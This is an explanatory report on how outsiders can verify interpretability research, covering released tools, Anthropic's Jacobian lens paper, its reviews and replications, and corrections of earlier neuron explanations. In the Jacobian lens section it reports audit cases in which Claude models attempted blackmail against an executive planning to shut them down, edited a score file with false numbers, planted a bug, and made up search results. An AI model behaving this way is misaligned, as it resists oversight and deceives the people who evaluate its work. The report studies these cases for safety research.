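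### Code for the method

If an outsider builds a method from a written description and it fails, the method may be flawed or the outsider may have built it incorrectly. Released code removes much of this ambiguity. For example, the verbalizer is sensitive to how much researchers scale up the activations before feeding them in. Without the code, someone who guessed the scaling factor badly could wrongly conclude that NLAs don't work.

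Outsiders can also use released code to try changes that the developer hasn't tested properly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a logarithm in the verbalizer's reward, though they say it no longer serves its original purpose. Their informal experiments suggest that removing it might make the explanations more coherent. A commenter in the forum thread proposed a more ambitious change, in which a third model would reword the explanations during training. This should destroy any private code that the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed.

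Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools let outsiders examine how features affect one another. The original paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes building a "replacement model" by swapping parts of a language model for a transcoder, a network that imitates those parts using readable features. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing a particular output. Since the replacement model only approximates the language model, the graph could show steps that don't occur in the language model.

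In May 2025 Anthropic released a library that draws these graphs for open-weight models, and a website for exploring them. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), users can annotate and share the graphs, and can change a feature's value to see whether the model's output changes as they expect. Changing feature values is the most useful of these options for catching errors. Anthropic had tried the library on two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and also published graphs it hadn't analysed yet so that others could look for interesting circuits in them.

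Outsiders can't check the developer's own training run using released code alone, even if the code is good. For the main phase of training its NLAs for open models, Anthropic took half of the activations from chats. It trained its NLAs for Claude on a mix that was about 95% ordinary text, so the two sets of NLAs could have different faults.

### Tools already trained for open-weight models

The circuit-tracing library needs a trained transcoder for every model it is used on. For Gemma, Anthropic used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already trained and released. Without them, people who downloaded the code would have had to run a long training job before they could draw a graph.

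Anthropic released trained NLAs for four models from other companies: Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion and 27 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). The model card for the Qwen verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, lists a reconstruction score of 0.752 and an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. It also lists the two public datasets the training text came from, one of chats and one of web pages. The score comes from the same mix of text, so an outsider could usefully measure it on other kinds of text, such as legal contracts or computer code.

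Outsiders could also count the false statements in explanations, because they know what text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer two rules of thumb that anyone can test on the open models: an explanation with a wrong detail usually still has the right theme, and a statement that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

With a trained SAE, a reader could investigate the deception claim more directly, though in a different model. A common way to find a feature, which the Qwen team describes in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), is to collect examples with and without the property and see which features differ most in average activation. The reader could start with lies and true statements, and then try the best candidate on cases that separate deception from the things that accompany it:

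- a novel in which the villain lies
- an honest mistake about a date
- a plan to keep a birthday party secret

If the feature is active for the party but not for ordinary lies about money, "secrecy" would be a better label. The reader could then suppress the feature. If the model still lies just as often, the feature probably has little to do with producing lies, even if it helps the model recognise them.

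If several open models turned out to have secrecy features that looked like deception features, the developer's claim would seem doubtful, though it could still be true.

### An interactive demo

A demo website lets more people check the research because they only need to enter a question, whereas downloading and running a model with 27 billion parameters takes equipment and skill. But visitors to the website can do less than someone who has downloaded the model and its tools.

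Most demos in this field are on Neuronpedia, a website run by the group Decode Research. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba have tools there, and the site also lists releases from Apollo Research, the open-source group EleutherAI, and researchers at Fudan and Stanford. Each SAE feature has its own page with an automatic label and the texts that activate it most, so critics of a label can link to the exact feature. Decode Research also maintains SAELens, a library for training SAEs, and Neuronpedia has extended its circuit-tracing service to Gemma 3. Neuronpedia also hosted a demo of the Jacobian lens when Anthropic published it later in 2026.

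Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets visitors choose a ready-made scenario, such as planning a rhyme, or chat freely with Gemma or Llama, and read the explanation for each token. Lin and Chanin's post of the same title on the site's blog (2026) describes a programming interface for larger experiments. By default, each user can make 120 requests an hour for up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens an hour. This is enough to test a suspicion, but a systematic study would need a higher limit, which researchers can request by email. Neuronpedia also accepts natural language autoencoders that other people have trained, so readers can compare versions.

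Visitors found problems within hours of the release. One commenter in the forum thread thought Llama's explanations made no sense in an example where it has to lie about 1+1, and that Gemma's were similarly bad. A Neuronpedia developer agreed that Llama's explanations were often poor, but took the blame for this example. The site had received two versions of the Llama NLA, and the example had probably used the less coherent one. The commenter had found a real fault, but no one could tell from the website alone whether it came from the method, the training or the site.

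Another visitor tried to reproduce the paper's Russian-language behaviour in a demo model and failed. The developer explained that examples about Claude's own training shouldn't transfer to other models, while general ones such as planning a rhyme do. Failing to reproduce the Russian example in another model is therefore not evidence against the claim about Claude.

The functions a host enables also limit what visitors can test. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* lets them browse features from Alibaba's toolkit, but not run their own sentences through the model. This is a serious limitation in the deception example, because a page of strongly activating texts may show only lies, and the visitor couldn't enter the secret birthday party to see whether the feature responds to that too.

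### The studied model itself

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made unusually thorough checking possible by building models that are easier to understand. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could still perform the task well.

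One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A "quote detector" neuron is active for any opening mark, and a "quote type" neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to where the quoted text has to end. The models could still perform the tasks when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuits at its average value, but performance dropped sharply when they froze only the circuits.

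Gao and colleagues released the weights and circuits of every sparse model in their experiments. One of the models, described in OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, has 0.4 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. Outsiders can freeze the same nodes, or look for inputs on which the explanation should fail. Gao and colleagues tested a circuit that detects whether a list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal over all the text so far, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal. As predicted, the model closed nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The correct prediction is strong evidence for the explanation because it could easily have been wrong.

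The release also helps readers check for selective reporting. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand and chose them because they looked simple. They acknowledge that in harder tasks a concept is often still spread over several nodes. Readers can inspect the other circuits and see how much messier they are. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, by other researchers, looks beyond individual tasks and tests whether single weights in models of this kind have a consistent meaning across all the training text. That test requires access to the weights.

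These sparse models can't show whether the most capable models work the same way. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever be efficient enough to compete.

Google DeepMind instead builds tools for ordinary models that anyone can already download. *Gemma Scope* (2024) provides more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, for Gemma 2. They cover every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Its successor covers all of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to the post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of ten models, five of them trained for chat. Chat models matter for the deception example because a model that only continues text has less occasion to deceive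 a user. If the developer had made its claim about Gemma 3, a sceptic could test the paper's feature on the villain, the wrong date and the birthday party. Google's commercial Gemini models are closed, so similar claims about them would be much harder to check.

Alibaba's toolkit is almost as open. *Qwen-Scope* provides 14 sets of SAEs for seven Qwen models with 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters, again covering every layer. Some of its claims are specific enough to test directly. In one example, a model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team found that feature 6159, which it labels as Chinese language, was highly active, and that suppressing it removed the Chinese. Outsiders can repeat this kind of intervention and look for side effects, such as the model losing its ability to translate into Chinese on request.

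However, outsiders can't retrain the SAEs on the same data. Alibaba Cloud reports that they were trained on 0.5 billion tokens from the models' own pretraining data, which *Qwen-Scope* describes as in-house. If a feature looks strange, outsiders can't easily tell whether a quirk of that sample caused it. The licence is also less permissive than Apache 2.0. A Qwen model card prohibits using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for "non-scientific research purposes" and gives the project's owner the final say on what this means. Ordinary academic tests are probably allowed, but a critic who wanted to show how easily one feature could disable a safeguard might be less sure that the licence permits it.

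### What the tools cost to build

Training a single SAE takes fairly little computation. For *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers trained one on a language model in about 24 hours using one A100, a processor common in AI research. But one SAE covers only one point in one model. At that rate, training 400 would take more than a year on the same processor, and those in *Gemma Scope* probably took more computation, since each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The whole project used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, and stored about 22 million gigabytes of activations. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 million gigabytes and more than a trillion trained parameters.

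NLAs are computationally demanding in a different way, because training one means training two copies of a language model. For Gemma 3 27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 16 H100s, which are faster than A100s, for a day and a half to raise the reconstruction score from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 processor-hours for one layer of one model, not counting the initial training on summaries. An NLA is also slow to use, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation it explains.

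Many university groups can afford to use *Gemma Scope*, though few could afford to build something like it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used 26 of its SAEs, one for each layer of a small Gemma model, and all the experiments took about 250 processor-hours, or less than three days on four processors. The SAEs are also still useful for comparison. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) compared new SAEs with those from *Gemma Scope*, which had been trained on at least eight times as many tokens.

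Shared tools also make disagreements easier to settle. If two groups train their own SAEs and reach different conclusions about deception, the difference might come from the SAEs, whereas groups that use the same SAE can argue about the same feature. But a flaw in a shared tool can affect everyone who uses it. Google DeepMind says that a newer training method in Gemma Scope 2 fixes certain flaws found in the original Gemma Scope. Those flaws could have affected any study that relied on the original SAEs.

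Outsiders can best check a developer's tools against a separate set made for the same model. Lin and Chanin list SAEs that Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, trained on a middle layer of Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, two of the models in Alibaba's toolkit. A reader who doubts one of Alibaba's features at that layer can look for it in Karvonen's SAE.

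## What did public review of the Jacobian lens paper check?

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method for reading words from the middle layers of a language model, with code, prompts and commentaries from three groups of outside experts. Reviewers and readers found that the method takes few resources to rebuild and picks out meaningful words in at least one open-weight model. But some of the paper's most persuasive results didn't clearly replicate in that model, and nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the experiments on Claude, which make up most of the paper.

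### How the lens works

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer uses these numbers and adds to their values. After the final layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores determine what it writes next.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to the list at a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there. It works fairly well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, where the model stores information in a different format. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, add a translation step. Their Jacobian lens (J-lens) works like this:

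1. Run a prompt through the model and calculate how much each number in the final-layer list would change if each number in the middle-layer list changed very slightly. These derivatives form a table known as the Jacobian. Include the effects on later tokens as well as on the current one.
2. Average the tables over all token positions and over 1,000 prompts.
3. Multiply an activation by the averaged table, apply $W_U$, and read off the tokens with the highest scores.

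Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The averaged table and the lens are then

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

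A toy model with two numbers per list shows what the translation does. In the final list, the first number is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "web". On average, adding 1 to the first middle-layer number adds 1 to the "spider" score, and adding 1 to the second adds 1 to both scores. If the middle-layer list is (1, 2), the J-lens gives "spider" a score of 1 + 2 = 3 and "web" a score of 2, so its top word is "spider". The logit lens would treat (1, 2) as the final scores, so its top word would be "web".

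The averaging matters because derivatives from a single prompt depend on what the model is doing in that prompt. The average shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to say across many contexts, even if the model says none of them in the current one.

The paper's best-known example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8". In the middle layers the J-lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This could still be a side effect of some other process that produces the 8, so the researchers intervened. Each word has its own direction in the activations, its J-lens vector. They measured how strongly the activation contained the vectors for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two strengths, and left everything else alone. If the matrix $V$ has the two vectors as its columns, $V^{+}$ is the operation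 that measures their strengths in an activation $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges two numbers, then

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The swap exchanges an activation's strengths for "spider" and "ant", so strengths of 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5. After the swap, Claude answered "6".

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 two-step questions. The swap produced the answer that matched the new intermediate word 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also considered whether the swap might change the answer directly, because the "spider" vector contains a bit of "8" and the "ant" vector a bit of "6". In that case, swapping "spider" for "ant" should work at the same layers as swapping "8" for "6". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which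 suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out the answer.

### What the paper claims

The paper's larger claim draws on global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes unconsciously and in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that something similar has developed in Claude. They define the J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can add up to. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

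Part of the evidence is that Claude can report what is in the J-space. Asked to think of a sport and then name it, Claude said "soccer", which the lens had already shown. When the researchers swapped "soccer" for "rugby", Claude said "rugby". They also split representations of concepts into the part inside the J-space, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

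Claude can also bring things into the J-space on request. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly, and the lens showed "orange" as it did so.

The evidence that many processes can use the same J-space content is more mixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an example in which a single swap of "France" for "China" changes Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. The full paper gives the success rate for such swaps over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked most often for countries and least often for numbers. Someone who read only the summary would probably expect the effect to be much more reliable.

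Claude seems to rely on the J-space for some tasks and not others. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as Claude read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they removed the strongest J-space contents across many layers, Claude's accuracy stayed about the same on multiple-choice questions but fell almost to zero on two-step questions.

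The paper also presents the lens as a way to audit models. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens would catch every dangerous plan. It can only identify concepts that have a single-token name, its readings sometimes make no sense, and well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.

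### What the neuroscientists' questions added

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the paper. In May and June 2026 they exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project at Anthropic. In their published commentary, Dehaene and Naccache mark the passages about findings that arrived after their first draft, so readers can see some of what changed during the review.

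They objected that the draft hadn't demonstrated ignition. According to their theory, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either enters the brain's workspace fully or fades away. They suggested presenting stimuli of graded strength to test whether the J-space switches on abruptly. The published paper includes a similar experiment. The researchers replaced a country name in Claude's input with a numerical blend of two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they settled close to one country or the other. The researchers first measured this without the J-lens, so the sharp transition isn't just an artifact of that method.

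Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 concepts was a lot for a workspace, since most estimates for human working memory are around three or four. Later analyses made the number look less surprising. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all the animal words appeared in the J-space within the first few items, including ones it hadn't reached yet. Claude was probably representing the category "animals" through many separate words, so a count of active words overstates the number of ideas.

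Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test based on experiments in which people must resist an automatic response. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers removed the "France" vector from the early part of the workspace, Claude could still name France when asked for the implied country, but when asked for a different one, it wrongly named France about five times as often. The researchers also tried a version of a conditioning test, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. The results suggest that Claude needs the J-space when other words come between the two, but Dehaene and Naccache describe them as preliminary.

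Anthropic ran all these experiments itself, so the reviewers improved the tests but did not independently confirm the results. The reviewers also have an interest in the outcome, because the paper supports a theory they spent decades developing. They call the paper a landmark in consciousness research. Dehaene discloses that he used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary.

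### Does the evidence show a workspace?

The second commentary is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. They asked how much of the paper's conclusion follows from its results, and ran no experiments of their own. Outsiders can do this kind of review without access to the model.

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that Claude has some representations that it can report and use flexibly. A stronger claim is that these belong to a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how its contents affect the rest of the model. The strongest is that this stream works like the workspace in the neuroscientific theory, which connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them. Butlin and colleagues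 think the paper strongly supports the weakest claim. They see signs of a unified stream but aren't convinced. On the strongest claim, the paper itself says it provides no evidence of clearly separate modules.

Their best argument is that the J-lens picks out directions because they affect what the model says, so it is less surprising that those directions also have unusually large effects inside the model. The directions could have these effects without sharing a common mechanism. For example, some might matter for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little influence on each other.

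Gurnee and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that are especially good at copying J-space content. When they switched these heads off, the rate at which Claude could report a concept planted in its J-space fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't reduce it. This looks like a shared mechanism, but Butlin and colleagues find the evidence inconclusive. The scores used to choose the heads are averages over many vectors, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

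They also worry that the lens depends on a vocabulary of tokens. A model may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", and none for "sheepdog". The J-lens could then count one concept three times and miss another entirely. If Claude has a workspace, the J-space is probably a distorted picture of it. This makes any estimate of the workspace's capacity unreliable, including those the researchers added during the review.

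They remain highly uncertain whether language models have experiences at all, but they call the results the most significant evidence on consciousness from mechanistic interpretability so far. A reader who doubts that a workspace is enough for experience could accept every measurement in the paper and still reject that assessment.

### Nanda's replication on an open model

Neel Nanda, who now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed a replication to *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023. Anthropic sent him an advance draft of the Jacobian lens paper, and he worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia of the MATS training programme to rebuild the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They used 25 prompts, each 128 tokens long, instead of 1,000. The table shows what they found.

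| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item the model has chosen, such as a sport | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Asking the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Looking for distinct bands of layers | Similar bands, but less clean and more numerous |
| Finding and swapping intermediate words in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Finding intermediate words in prompts with typos | Replicated |
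| Finding intermediate words in association prompts | Low scores, which Nanda blames on a test that allowed only one right answer |
| Swapping the intermediate word in two-step facts | Some effect, but swapping the final answer worked better throughout |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step facts matter most because they are the same kind of evidence as the spider example. Nanda's example is a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. The model could then be combining these two parts in parallel, without first identifying France and then looking up its capital. Swapping out "France" would still change the answer, because it would also remove part of "Paris".

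Nanda thinks the timing of the swaps makes this unlikely in Claude, but he couldn't rule it out in Qwen. He suspects his questions were too easy and included too many closely related pairs like France and Paris. This is plausible, but it means the replication provides little independent support for the spider result.

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated, which seems generous. He was particularly impressed by the paper's arithmetic example, where the intermediate results appeared in the right order at successive layers, and he saw no good alternative explanation for its rhyming results. Neither result replicated on Qwen. He says his team may have made a mistake, or Qwen may be less capable. Either explanation could be right, but his confidence in those results still comes from Anthropic's own data. He himself confirmed only that, on a different company's model, the J-lens can find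 meaningful words the model hasn't said, and that changing them sometimes changes what the model does.

He divides the paper into four claims. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in some kind of working memory, though he already suspected this. He accepts that the J-lens finds it better than the logit lens does. He is "somewhat persuaded" that the lens is useful in practice, and he declines to judge the comparison with a global workspace. He warns that some finer details about the J-space may have other explanations or may not hold in other models.

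Nanda's most specific doubt is about the blackmail experiment. Removing the directions for words like "fake" may simply stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test. Since the model reads its own written reasoning, that alone might change its behavior. The proportion of runs in which it wrote that it was being tested did fall from 71% to 3%. Nanda still expects a real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. At the 7% rate seen after the removal, one would expect about four attempts in those runs. The argument is reasonable, but four is a small number, and those runs may have differed in other ways.

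Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations that investigators can test by other means. He was impressed by a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 ignored some search results and made up others. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", which suggested that Claude had taken the results as an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation. He also expects many false positives, and wants data on how often they occur.

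### What the replication found that the paper hadn't

Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for whole phrases. Since the J-lens can only use single tokens as labels, its labels can express more complex ideas in Qwen than in a model whose tokens are mostly English. Nanda's team noticed that four tokens with meanings like "what does this mean" and "this sentence" tended to appear when the text was ambiguous. For instance, they appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line", where the model had to identify the text as a song or poem. "Song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards.

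The team then steered the model away from these tokens. Qwen normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but in one example with steering, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Across puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay, the steered model recognised the context less often.

These results are preliminary. The team tested two prompts in each of the three categories and generated 50 responses to each. They chose prompts in which the tokens were especially prominent. Removing the tokens' directions, a gentler intervention than steering against them, had little effect. Steering could also have made the model worse at subtle language in general, although the team discarded incoherent and off-topic answers. If the finding holds up, the lens can sometimes show what kind of processing a model is about to do, as well as the facts it is using.

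### How much it costs to repeat

The J-lens takes little compute because it needs no training in the usual sense. For each prompt, the computer makes one backward pass through the model for every number in the final-layer list, and each pass gives the derivatives for all the earlier layers. The compute needed is therefore proportional to the number of prompts. The paper's tests showed that 10 prompts work almost as well as 1,000, and Nanda considers the results from even one prompt respectable.

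His team also tried a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. With four prompts, this took about an hour on eight H200 processors. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they didn't check it very carefully. By comparison, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took 576 processor-hours on somewhat slower hardware. Nanda says a coding agent did a pretty good job of building the lens from the paper, but he recommends checking its work against the paper's tests.

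At this price, many people could afford to test the lens. Nanda also wants to build one for Gemini, Google's closed model. That would test whether the method works on another company's most capable models, but outsiders would again have to rely on the developer's account.

### Tests by later readers

Several readers tried the lens after publication, mostly on small models. The explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and Neuronpedia hosts lens readings for several open models. These demonstrations show that the code runs and that the words the lens produces often look sensible, but they can't establish how often it is wrong, because a single good example is enough for a demonstration.

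One reader tested the Jacobian lens more rigorously as a detector, applying the version Neuronpedia had released for Qwen 2.5 7B to a model that sometimes followed hints without saying so. The reader knew which answers had relied on a hint and could therefore score the lens's accuracy. The reader also set the analysis and the margin for success in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

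The lens scored 0.746 on new examples. A simple baseline that counts the words in the transcript, giving more weight to rare ones, scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the reader's margin. An investigator might therefore learn almost as much from the words in the transcript as from the model's internals, at least for this behaviour.

The reader also checked for false alarms by running the lens on matching prompts that had no hints but were labelled as if they did. The lens scored 0.591, with an uncertainty range of 0.532 to 0.659. Chance is 0.5 on the usual scale for detectors, so the whole range is above chance, although the reader took the result to mean that the lens was at chance and hadn't invented any hidden behaviour. The lens may have been detecting some other difference between the prompts, which could also have helped it on the real examples. When the reader removed the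 model's written reasoning, the lens scored 0.620, not much better than on the false labels.

This test covered one small model with one artificial behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how well the lens would work in an audit of a more capable model. It does support Nanda's view that the lens is better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. His prediction of many false positives remains largely untested.

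### Did the GPT-2 test measure what the paper claims?

Another reader, who described themselves as a beginner and used AI to write the code, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2, a family of small models that OpenAI released in 2019. The reader measured how highly each lens ranked, at each layer, the word that the model went on to predict. On the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. On the next size up, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers, and the two were practically tied at the other.

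When the reader replaced the Jacobian with the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged, the results exactly matched the logit lens's, as they should. The reader's first lens used only 30 text samples, but increasing this to 150 made no real difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sample, which often have unusually large activations, improved the J-lens's typical rank for the right word in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. The logit lens still did better, usually ranking the right word in the top few dozen.

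However, the paper doesn't claim that the J-lens is good at predicting the next word. Its appendix reports that on Claude, too, the J-lens was the worst of three methods at this. Gurnee and colleagues regard that as an advantage, because they want to find the steps that lead to an answer. In the spider example, the next word is "8", so a lens that correctly showed "spider" in the middle layers would do badly on the GPT-2 test. The tuned lens, which researchers train to predict the next word, was the best of the three at doing so and the worst at finding intermediate steps. On a question where the model had to think of Mars to reach the answer "red", the tuned lens mostly showed "red" from early on.

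The reader's second test was somewhat closer to the paper's claims. It measured how well each lens predicted the words one to five tokens ahead, and the J-lens again did worse. A model can be disposed to say a word without actually saying it, just as "spider" doesn't appear anywhere in Claude's answer. The J-lens can therefore do poorly on this test even though its method includes effects on later tokens and Anthropic's summary describes it as finding patterns that make a word more likely in the future.

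A fairer test would use questions that GPT-2 can answer only through a known intermediate word, and check whether that word appears. Enough such questions might be hard to find because GPT-2 is so weak. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether smaller models have a workspace, so even a clear failure on GPT-2 wouldn't contradict their results for Claude.

The test may still have found a practical problem. A third reader, who built a J-lens for the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, also found it worse than the logit lens at predicting the next word. This reader traced the problem to a few very strong directions that favoured punctuation and grammar over meaning. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $J_\ell$ helped at every layer. This is partly to be expected, because it blends the J-lens with the logit lens, which was already better. But at layer 12 the blend scored 0.294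 and the logit lens 0.275, so the Jacobian may have helped too. Some of this reader's measurements used only 32 samples, and a difference that small could be chance. Anyone using the lens on a small model should probably try this correction and check that the lens can find known intermediate words.

### What nobody outside could test

Anthropic released the prompts for the experiments in the main text, so anyone can ask Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. But outsiders can't look for "spider" in its middle layers or replace it with "ant". They can't recompute the 54% and 70% success rates, remove the J-space to see which abilities Claude loses, or repeat the experiment with blended country names.

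Outsiders also can't fully check the findings that matter most for safety. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false numbers. In another case, the model failed to find a bug and decided to plant one, and the lens showed "panic" just as it switched to this plan. The lens ranks the whole vocabulary at every token and every layer, which leaves a lot of room for selecting suggestive words. The obvious check is to count how often "manipulation" appears when Claude edits a file honestly, but outsiders can't do this without the model's activations.

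Outsiders also can't repeat the paper's training experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers trained the model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its behaviour. Its dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when they removed the J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection. An outside team could try the same training on an open model, but a failure would be as hard to interpret as Nanda's failed tests of rhyme and arithmetic.

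Someone with access to Claude's activations could settle much of this quickly, though they would need Anthropic's permission. Ten prompts would probably be enough to build a lens for Sonnet 4.5, and the 50 two-step questions are already public.

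## What has later work corrected in published interpretability findings?

When later work has corrected published interpretability findings, it has usually shown that a measurement meant less than people assumed, and seldom that the measurement was wrong. This happened to OpenAI's machine-written explanations of neurons, to sparse autoencoders, and perhaps to a famous neuron that seemed to respond to two unrelated things, cats and cars. Anthropic's circuit tracing has held up better, though mostly on small models.

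### OpenAI's explanations of neurons

In May 2023 OpenAI published short explanations, written by GPT-4, of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes the method. OpenAI ran 60,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and found the five that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4 read those five excerpts and the activations, then wrote an explanation such as "days of the week". To score the explanation, OpenAI had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. A score above 0.8 was supposed to mean that the explanation covered most of what strongly activated the neuron.

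GPT-2 XL is an open-weight model, so anyone could check this. Roughly 1,700 explanations, the top 0.6%, had scored at least 0.8. Four months later, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether each neuron responded to words that fit its explanation, using sentences that contained those words. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those fit the explanation. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the words that fit, and only 50% of the words that activated them fit the explanation. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

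An explanation could score well and still be this inaccurate because five of the ten scoring excerpts were the neuron's strongest and the other five were random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and an explanation that wrongly says "2000 and 2001". The scoring exposes the mistake only if one of the random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts do, the chance of this is

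$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%, so the explanation would nearly always get a perfect score.

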